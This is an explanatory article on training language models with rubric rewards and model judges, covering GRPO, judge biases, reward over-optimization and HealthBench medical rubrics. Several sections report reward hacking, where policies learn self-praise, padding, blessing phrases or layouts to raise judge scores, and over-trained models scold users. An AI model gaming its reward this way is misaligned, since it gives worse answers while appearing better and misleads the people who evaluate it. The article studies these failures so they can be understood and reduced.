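# Rubric rewards: training language models with model graders and human scoring standards

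## Training on answers that no program can check

Rubric rewards are a way to train language models on tasks with no single right answer. People, or a strong model working from people's answers, list what a good reply should contain. Another language model grades replies from the model being trained against that list, and training makes higher-graded replies more likely. The method spread in 2025, after training with automatic checks had made models much better at mathematics and programming. Developers wanted similar gains in medicine, writing and other work that can't be checked automatically.

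Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the simple example of asking a model to add up all the prime numbers below 20. The model can reason in any way, as long as it puts its final number in a marked place. A short program extracts that number and gives a score of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. Code is scored similarly, but the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward.

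One test case in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is a message from a parent: "My baby has a fever." A useful reply might ask the baby's age and say which signs call for a doctor at once, but there is no single correct answer to compare it with. Replies are instead graded on two criteria written by physicians, each worth five points, and neither rewards breadth. According to the grading model, one trained model's 10,890-character reply met neither criterion, while another model's reply, about half as long, met both. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain that medical answers are hard to check with a simple test because a good one has to be correct, complete, relevant, safe and well reasoned all at once.

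A short story is even harder to check than a medical answer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the fact that open-ended stories lack ground truth, meaning a known correct answer to compare with. Lambert makes the same point by asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printing both, and asking which is better. Two readers can disagree about that without either being mistaken, because the standard for judging creative writing is itself open to dispute. A doctor's answer about a fever can be mistaken, since medicine has facts that experts would insist on, even though no program can check for them.

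### From a reward to an update

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. Lambert's first example is a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It gets +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many trials, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The rule that picks the action is called the policy, and the score is called the reward.

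With language models, the policy is the model being trained, and the prompt is the situation. A whole answer counts as one action, so the reward usually comes once, after the last word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-reward answers more likely. Because the model is already capable when this training starts, developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. The rest of the process is the same whether the reward comes from a program, a person or another model.

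Much of the work on rubric rewards uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. A reward of 0.6 means little until one knows what to expect on that prompt. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict this. GRPO drops the second network and compares answers with each other:

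1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward.
3. A program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain by moving these probabilities.

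Written as a formula, the third step is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a bad answer makes even its good sentences less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Subtracting the mean, 0.5, gives −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing these by the standard deviation, about 0.224, gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The policy moves towards the last two answers and away from the first two. The standard deviation here follows the formula in *FairJudge* (2026), which divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by the group size before taking the square root. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which shrinks the outer advantages to about ±1.16.

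Only the differences within the group matter here. If the grader adds 0.1 to every score, the advantages don't change. They also stay the same if all four answers are very poor and score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the small gaps back up. Training therefore reinforces the best answer in a poor group as strongly as the best answer in a good one.

An error that favours one answer over another is a different matter. Say the grader wrongly gives the second answer 0.7 instead of 0.4:

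| Answer | Correct score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.2 | −1.65 |
| Second | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

The policy now moves towards an answer it should have moved away from. It also learns less from the third and fourth answers, whose scores were correct.

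Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive a formula for how often to expect such a flip, assuming that the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed. By this formula, an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean of its group of four gets an advantage with the correct sign about 88% of the time if the errors are typically as large as the real differences between answers. If the errors are twice that size, the figure falls to 72%, compared with 50% by chance.

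Their experiments suggest that errors on this scale matter in practice. They made 55 variants of each of 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, changing the order or wording but not the plan itself. Three language models then graded the variants. For the medium and good plans with eight travellers, the variance in scores across variants was 2.6 times the variance from grading the same text repeatedly. Plans that must balance eight people's conflicting wishes are unusually hard to grade, so this figure probably overstates the problem for simpler prompts.

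A grader's random errors partly cancel out over thousands of prompts. Model graders also have consistent biases, such as favouring longer answers, which push the policy towards the favoured trait throughout training. The policy can then raise its reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

When every answer in a group is right, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. This does little harm by itself. But many rewards combine correctness with small bonuses for length or format, and when the answers tie on correctness, the bonuses alone determine the advantages. *EFRame* (2025) warns that a wrong answer can then be reinforced just for being shorter. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If three answers score 0.50 and one scores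 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of about 1.73, more than the best answer got in the example above. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. The drawback is a weaker push on hard prompts where only one or two attempts succeed, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

The group average is also only an estimate. *CoRPO* (2025) puts the typical group at 4 to 16 answers and points out that in about half of groups, the average falls below the policy's long-run average score. In those groups, an answer somewhat worse than the policy's usual standard can still get a positive advantage. This is more of a problem with the graded scores that open-ended tasks produce than with right-or-wrong scores.

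### How a model grades an answer

A language model that grades answers is called a judge, though some papers call it a verifier or grader. In the simplest setup, the judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns a Likert score, a single overall rating on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10. This takes little effort and works for any task. But the judge doesn't state its criteria, so a 6 might mean that the answer was incomplete, badly organised, or wrong on one point. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, attributes unreliable and inconsistent verdicts to this lack of stated criteria.

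A judge can also choose between two answers, which people often find easier than scoring them. Fein and colleagues built their test of story judges from 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach to open-ended tasks, developers collect many such choices and train a separate reward model to predict them. But a choice does not show how much better the winner is, and GRPO requires a number for every answer. *ConRub-Med* (2026) simply assigns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser.

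The third option is a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with weights, for one prompt or one kind of task. Lambert reprints a rubric with ten criteria for a prompt asking a museum curator to suggest five obscure ancient artifacts. A program could almost check whether the response lists exactly five distinct artifacts, but not whether its language stimulates curiosity, which is another of the criteria. The judge usually marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is a weighted average of the marks.

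The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a scoring guide that describes what markers should look for and how stronger work differs from weaker work. Teachers' rubrics can be holistic, with one overall mark, or analytic, with a mark for each aspect of the work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds an "atomic" form for language models, in which each criterion is a single yes-or-no question.

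A rubric makes the standard visible, but the judge credits only what the rubric mentions. *ConRub-Med* includes a case where two answers to a radiation-dose question got identical criterion scores, even though one contained an extra factor of 3,600 from treating a per-hour figure as per-second. A judge comparing the two answers directly picked the correct one, regardless of the order in which they were presented.

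With any of these forms, the developer can also show the judge a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that judges do poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, and a reference partly makes up for this. But the judge may then underrate a good answer that looks nothing like the reference.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reference answers help in medicine. The study trained the same small model under different rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. The model scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings, and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. Reference answers also helped when a language model wrote the rubrics. Training on rubrics written without them gave 32.0%, compared with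 35.9% for rubrics written with them. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, which probably favors the rubric-trained models, but that cannot explain either gain from reference answers.

### Where people come in

Once training starts, a model grades the answers, often many thousands of them. People's influence has to come from what they provide beforehand and what they check as training runs.

People can write the criteria, but it takes a lot of work. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, each of the 2,500 cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria. Its developers chose that number after a pilot in which shorter lists missed core content and longer ones included minor details. Some criteria come from a shared bank on matters such as safety and communication, but about 42% apply to only one case, often naming a specific drug dose or laboratory threshold. Because of this work, many training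 projects let a model write the rubrics, and they may not lose much by doing so. In the HealthBench comparison, human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, about the same as model-written rubrics that drew on reference answers.

Someone also has to decide how much weight each criterion gets. Gunjal and colleagues had a model label every criterion, then set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. Under that scheme, an answer that misses one essential fact can make up for it by meeting four optional criteria. Deciding whether to allow this takes medical judgement as much as technical judgement.

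Reference answers are a third way to bring human standards into training, provided that experts wrote or approved them. When a stronger model supplies the reference, humans contribute less, and the model's errors carry over into any rubric based on that reference.

People can also grade a sample of answers to see whether the judge agrees with them. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for three leading models that they used to check a weaker training judge. On medical and scientific answers, the three scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against human graders, on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Human graders agree with one another about as well, which is reassuring about the judges but also means that the graders disagree a fair amount among themselves.

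Finally, people can supply examples of good work. *POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories, using a judge's rubric scores and adding human-written reference stories to GRPO training. This seems especially useful in fiction, because a small model may write only dull stories for a given prompt, and GRPO alone would still reinforce the least dull of them.

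## 2022 to 2024: models replace human graders, and their biases are found

RLHF, the usual method before rubrics, trains the policy on scores from a reward model that predicts people's choices. The policy can exploit any gap between those scores and what people want. Researchers had often seen this happen but had rarely measured it, because checking whether answers were still improving took many human ratings.

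Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human graders by using a model instead. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as correct. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose at first. With more optimization, the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

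They tried two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Simple formulas fit the gold score in both cases:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors offset it. If, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75.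 The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original policy worked like stopping early. It gave no better gold score at a given distance from that policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might change this.

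Random error alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. Under fairly mild assumptions, noise unrelated to quality makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but does not make it fall. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of each gain in the proxy score reflects a real gain in quality. The fall therefore suggests that the proxies made errors that optimization could exploit, or at least that the noise was unusually distributed. The experiment probably understates the problem in real RLHF, since the gold model is itself an imperfect copy of human judgement.

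The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true quality, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits there too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Developers therefore could not use their results to work out how many more human labels to buy, a question that stayed open for years.

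### Written principles replace some human labels

RLHF also hides its standard. Nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and say what they add up to. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels about harm with 16 written principles, which a language model applied. They kept human labels for helpfulness. The method has four steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
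2. The model criticises its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times per prompt. A fresh model trains on the rewrites.
3. The fresh model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads one principle and picks the better answer.
4. A preference model learns from these choices and from the human choices about helpfulness. Its score becomes the reward.

The preference model was trained on 182,831 comparisons made by a model and 135,296 made by people. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. But the test somewhat favored the new assistant, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, while the people who made the older labels had probably preferred evasive answers.

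Over-optimization also occurred here. Over-trained models scolded users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction, using many principles, and limiting how confident the labels could be all seemed to help. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, it put nearly all its probability on one answer, and Bai and colleagues got the best results by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

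According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, explicit criteria up to 2023 were used mainly to evaluate models. Constitutional AI had already used written standards in training, but it differed substantially from a rubric reward. Its principles were general, each comparison used only one, and the policy's reward came from a preference model trained on those comparisons.

### The 2023 study behind model judges

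Language models became common as graders through their use in evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could replace human raters of chatbots. They wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. The researchers also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users talk to two anonymous models and choose between them.

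The study became known for finding that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted verdicts that changed with the order as ties, so the 85% figure leaves out those cases.

Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. GRPO is more like the closely matched case, because the judge has to rank answers from a single policy. Judges do even worse on harder pairs. A GPT-4o judge scored about 57% on *JudgeBench* (2024), a collection of such pairs, even though its prompt had it write its own reference answer first.

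Model judges also misgraded answers to questions they could solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they asked it to work out the solution before grading, the failures fell to 6, though it often copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference.

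### The known biases

**Position** bias is the easiest to measure, because the researcher only has to swap the two answers and ask the grader again. Zheng and colleagues made the test hard by using two similar answers to each question, both generated by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Claude-v1 also favoured the answer labelled "Assistant A", and renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and declare a winner only if the verdicts match.

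The order of the criteria can affect a rubric judge's scores, even when the judge reads one answer at a time and so can't favour the first answer. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shuffled the criteria for scientific answers, each scored from 0 to 4. Qwen3-14B kept every score unchanged for only 26% of the answers. Random variation between runs can explain little of this, because the judges gave the same score at least 98% of the time when only the random seed changed.

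To test for **length** bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. The 9% does not show that GPT-4 was nearly free of the bias, because this padding was crude and more natural padding is harder to spot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) still listed length bias among the failures that developers had reported from rubric training, where answers can keep getting longer.

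**Self-preference** is harder to isolate. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that judges gave each model with those that people gave. GPT-4 favoured its own answers by about 10% and Claude-v1 by about 25%, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that their data could not establish whether the judges had a self-preference bias. A clean test would have to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* still lists self-preference among the known biases of judges, and judges' preference for machine-written papers may be related. Self-preference is a reason to be careful when the judge and the policy come from the same family, because the policy then starts out writing in the judge's style.

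**Confident or flattering tone** is difficult to study in an ordinary judge because several biases act at once, so Wang and colleagues added one on purpose. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second checked for a single feature that earned an extra 0.5. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with and without this bonus. Training on the rubric judge alone raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for phrases of blessing, the score reached only 43.2, and with a bonus for praising its own answer, it fell to 36.1. These runs show how a policy responds to such a bias, but not how strong the bias is in an unmodified judge.

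**Formatting** was tested in the same way. On instruction-following tasks, the model trained with a bonus for a particular layout scored 27.3 on a strict benchmark, compared with 33.3 when trained without the bonus and 31.7 before training. On the medical data, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. The layout was difficult for such a small model, which produced it in only 66% of attempts even when told to. A larger model might exploit the same bias much more easily.

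Judges can also misread format. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on individual criteria and found that GPT-4o judged 67% of format structure criteria and 61% of ordering criteria correctly. A program could check many of these criteria, and the paper suggests using one for format structure.

### When a rule is one of many

A judge model can also interpret a rule differently depending on the other rules around it, which matters a great deal for rubrics because they may have dozens of criteria. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most detailed test of this effect.

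In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant called it generally safe, gave doses and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked this reply as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when the same rule was in a list of 57. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B judged a reply that urged a tipsy passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. It marked the reply as breaking the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given that rule alone, but marked the advice as safe when given the full list.

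The 57 rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Six judges assessed 500 conversations five times each, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether a reply broke a rule. Each judge checked the rules one at a time, in separate calls that also included any other rules the rule referred to. It also checked all 57 in a single call, giving a verdict on each rule and then on the list as a whole.

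Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change between the two settings, nearly always towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were in rules about style, such as "Be warm" or "Be creative", where some leniency may do no harm. But all six judges were also less likely to find a breach of the rule against pursuing other objectives, which is meant to be absolute.

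Liao and colleagues then measured how often the verdict on the whole list disagreed with the separate verdicts on each rule. They coded "no" as 0, "unsure" as ½ and "yes" as 1, and required the verdict on the list to equal the highest value given to any single rule, since breaking one rule counts as breaking the list. Judges failed this test in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. The overall verdict almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts from the same call, so the disagreement came from how judges read each rule rather than how they combined the verdicts.

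The growth with list length partly follows from the definition. Suppose a judge that checks each rule separately wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% with two rules and about 44% with 57, even if the judge makes no mistakes when given the full list. The changes in individual verdicts are better evidence that context matters than the growth is, but they don't show which verdict is right. A judge that marks a detailed answer as violating "Be concise and conversational" might reasonably change its verdict when it also sees a rule that asks for thoroughness.

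That defence is weak for rules meant to hold in all cases. The remedies were only partly successful. Making the judge go through every rule improved consistency for three judges and worsened it for two. Listing the rules in OpenAI's original order of priority had the same mixed result. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. A model also rewrote the rules to remove ambiguity. The two best rewrites added explicit priorities and exceptions. They made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent, but made 4% inconsistent.

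The study did not train a policy on any of these judges, and its rules apply to all conversations, whereas many rubric criteria apply to one prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* found a similar effect with actual rubrics. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it saw them one at a time or together, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. With around ten criteria per answer, an 11% chance of each verdict changing is enough to produce a figure that low. Judging criteria together did not always make scoring more lenient. In one example from another dataset, it raised one of three scores from 3 to 4 and lowered another from 3 to 2.

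Separate calls look safer, but it is less clear that they are more accurate. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 82% when judging one criterion per call and 70% when judging the whole list. However, their test included only criteria on which four judges had disagreed when reading whole lists, which probably makes whole-list judging look worse than it is. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* measured how often four untrained judges agreed with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench. Two agreed with it more when they saw the criteria together, and two when they saw them separately.

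Adding a criterion to a long rubric can therefore change the verdicts on the criteria already there. A developer who adds ten style criteria may weaken a safety criterion without changing its wording or weight. If the judge excuses a violation, only the answers containing it score higher, which removes a difference the policy should have learned from. Judging each criterion separately avoids this, but a prompt with 30 criteria and 64 answers then requires 1,920 calls to the judge.

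### How researchers measure agreement

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a trusted label. It can be badly misleading when most criteria are met. Suppose people find that 80 of 100 criteria are truly met, and a judge marks all 100 as met:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 correct verdicts out of 100 | 80% |
| F1 for "met" | 2 × 0.80 × 1.00 / (0.80 + 1.00) | 0.89 |
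| F1 for "not met" | no unmet criterion found | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | (0.89 + 0) / 2 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | (100% + 0%) / 2 | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) | 0 |

F1 combines precision and recall. For "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right, here 80 of 100. Recall is the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks as met, here all 80. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by ignoring the rarer verdict. Balanced accuracy averages the two recalls and leaves out precision.

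Cohen's kappa asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each side gives each verdict. This judge always answers "met" and people do so 80% of the time, so they would agree on 80% of criteria even if the judge never read the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

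Correcting for chance agreement makes the 2023 figures less impressive. Zheng and colleagues put chance agreement at 50% without ties and 33% with them. Using those values, GPT-4's 85% agreement with people without ties becomes a corrected score of 0.70, and its 66% agreement with ties becomes about 0.49.

The choice of test cases can matter more than the choice of measure. Pan and colleagues split their criteria into easy ones, where four judges agreed after looking at each criterion separately, and hard ones, where they still disagreed. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard set. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard set with 85%, but it had also helped decide the correct labels there, which surely raised its score. Two people who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 85% of them, so small differences between the top judges mean little.

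None of these measures shows whether a judge's errors follow a pattern. A judge that makes scattered mistakes can have the same kappa as one whose mistakes nearly all favour longer answers, but the second judge is much worse for training.

### From benchmark to reward

Benchmark answers are not tailored to the judge, so a judge that scores every model too high can still rank them correctly. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from a single model, showing them whole checklists and asking for no reasoning. The scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. This gap makes the absolute score nearly meaningless, but a developer who uses one of these judges throughout may still learn which of two models is better.

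In training, the policy's answers change in response to the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly adds 0.1 to any answer containing a certain phrase, and 2% of a model's answers contain it. The model's benchmark average rises by only 0.002, which nobody would notice. In GRPO, though, the phrase can make an answer score highest in a group of otherwise similar answers. Training then makes the phrase more common, so more groups contain it and training reinforces it more often. This stops only when nearly every answer has the phrase, because an equal bonus for every answer in a group cancels out.

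The 2023 study suggested that a small amount of training could greatly raise a model's rating from a model judge without adding much knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4's rating of it rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Some of the higher rating was surely deserved, because the original model had never learned to hold a conversation. But the researchers attributed the jump to the model quickly learning a style that GPT-4 preferred.

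How soon a policy begins exploiting a bias depends on whether the favoured feature is already more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. In Wang and colleagues' instruction-following runs, the policy began exploiting a bonus for certain words after 116 training steps, but took 478 to begin exploiting a bonus for self-praise. Early in training, the favoured words were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, but the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers, so ordinary training worked against it for a while. A short trial run could have ended before the policy began exploiting the self-praise bonus.

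Another model judge may not detect the damage done by a biased reward. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on the strict instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without it. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores to the same habits that the biased reward had reinforced.

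## 2025: physicians' scoring standards become a training reward

Arena-Hard lets the judge model decide what makes an answer good. In medicine, doctors can write scoring checklists in advance, as they did for HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. Within months, developers were using similar checklists as a training reward.

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations, some with ordinary users and some with health workers. The model under test writes a reply, and a judge checks it against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 48,562 criteria from 262 doctors, or nearly ten per conversation. Some criteria add points for things a good reply should contain, and others subtract points for mistakes.

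In one of the harder conversations, an obstetrics resident asks whether to raise a patient's basal insulin from 16 units to 20. The patient is 32 weeks pregnant and has gestational diabetes. Her fasting glucose is near 105 mg/dl, and the guideline the resident cites calls for stronger treatment above 95. A yes or no would leave out much of what the resident needs. Baichuan-M2's developers preferred the reply from their own medical model, which also warned about low blood sugar, called for checks on the fetus and suggested involving a diabetes educator.

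The benchmark has two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. OpenAI reported these scores for its own models in 2025:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 64.1% | 40.3% | 96.5% |
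| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o could score zero and still get some things right, because deductions can cancel the points a reply earns. More surprisingly, it trails GPT-5-thinking by only 7 points on the consensus criteria, compared with 35 on the full benchmark. Most of the difference between weak and strong models therefore seems to come from criteria outside the consensus set. Those criteria may not be controversial, since a second doctor may never have reviewed many of them. But training on the full set probably teaches the policy a good deal about what individual doctors like to see in a reply.

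### Turning criteria into a reward

OpenAI built HealthBench to test models. Gunjal and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, wanted to use the same kind of checklist to train them. They set four requirements for a rubric:

- It should reflect what experts consider necessary, including the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions. A good substitute for an expert will do if no expert is available.
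- It should cover accuracy, logic, completeness, style and safety, and include "pitfalls", which are common or dangerous mistakes.
- It should give more weight to the criteria that matter most, so that correct facts count for more than clear style.
- Each criterion should be self-contained, so that a person or a judge can check it without specialist knowledge.

A self-contained criterion includes the facts needed to check an answer, so a judge can use it to grade answers to questions it could not answer itself. For example, "recommends a suitable dose" requires the judge to determine the right dose, while "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" supplies it.

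Language models, not doctors, wrote the rubrics for the main experiments. Gunjal and colleagues took about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each, using the reference answer as a guide. OpenAI's o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 science questions. The researchers asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the models wrote an average of 7.5.

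The models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. An answer that failed an essential criterion was invalid. Important criteria covered key reasoning and completeness, and optional ones covered helpful extras. In the medical set, 31% of the criteria were essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls.

The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks every criterion separately, and a program computes the weighted average:

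reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts a prompt with 20 criteria on the same scale as one with 7. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating:

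reward = judge(prompt, answer, whole rubric)

The rating runs from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale it to between 0 and 1. With 16 answers per prompt, this method takes 16 ratings instead of about 120 separate verdicts, but the developer can't see which criteria lowered an answer's rating.

### A worked example

One of the published medical rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the imbalance) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Giving all of that at once is risky, so the recommended dose in the reference answer is about 150 mEq.

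These are the criteria in shortened form, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each label:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
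| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not overlook the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Total | | 5.3 |

An answer that meets every criterion except recommending the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A second answer applies the formula, recommends 150 mEq and warns about correcting too fast, but meets none of the other criteria. It scores 2.9/5.3, or 0.55. If both appeared in the same group, GRPO would favour the first, even though the question was how much to give and only the second recommends a dose.

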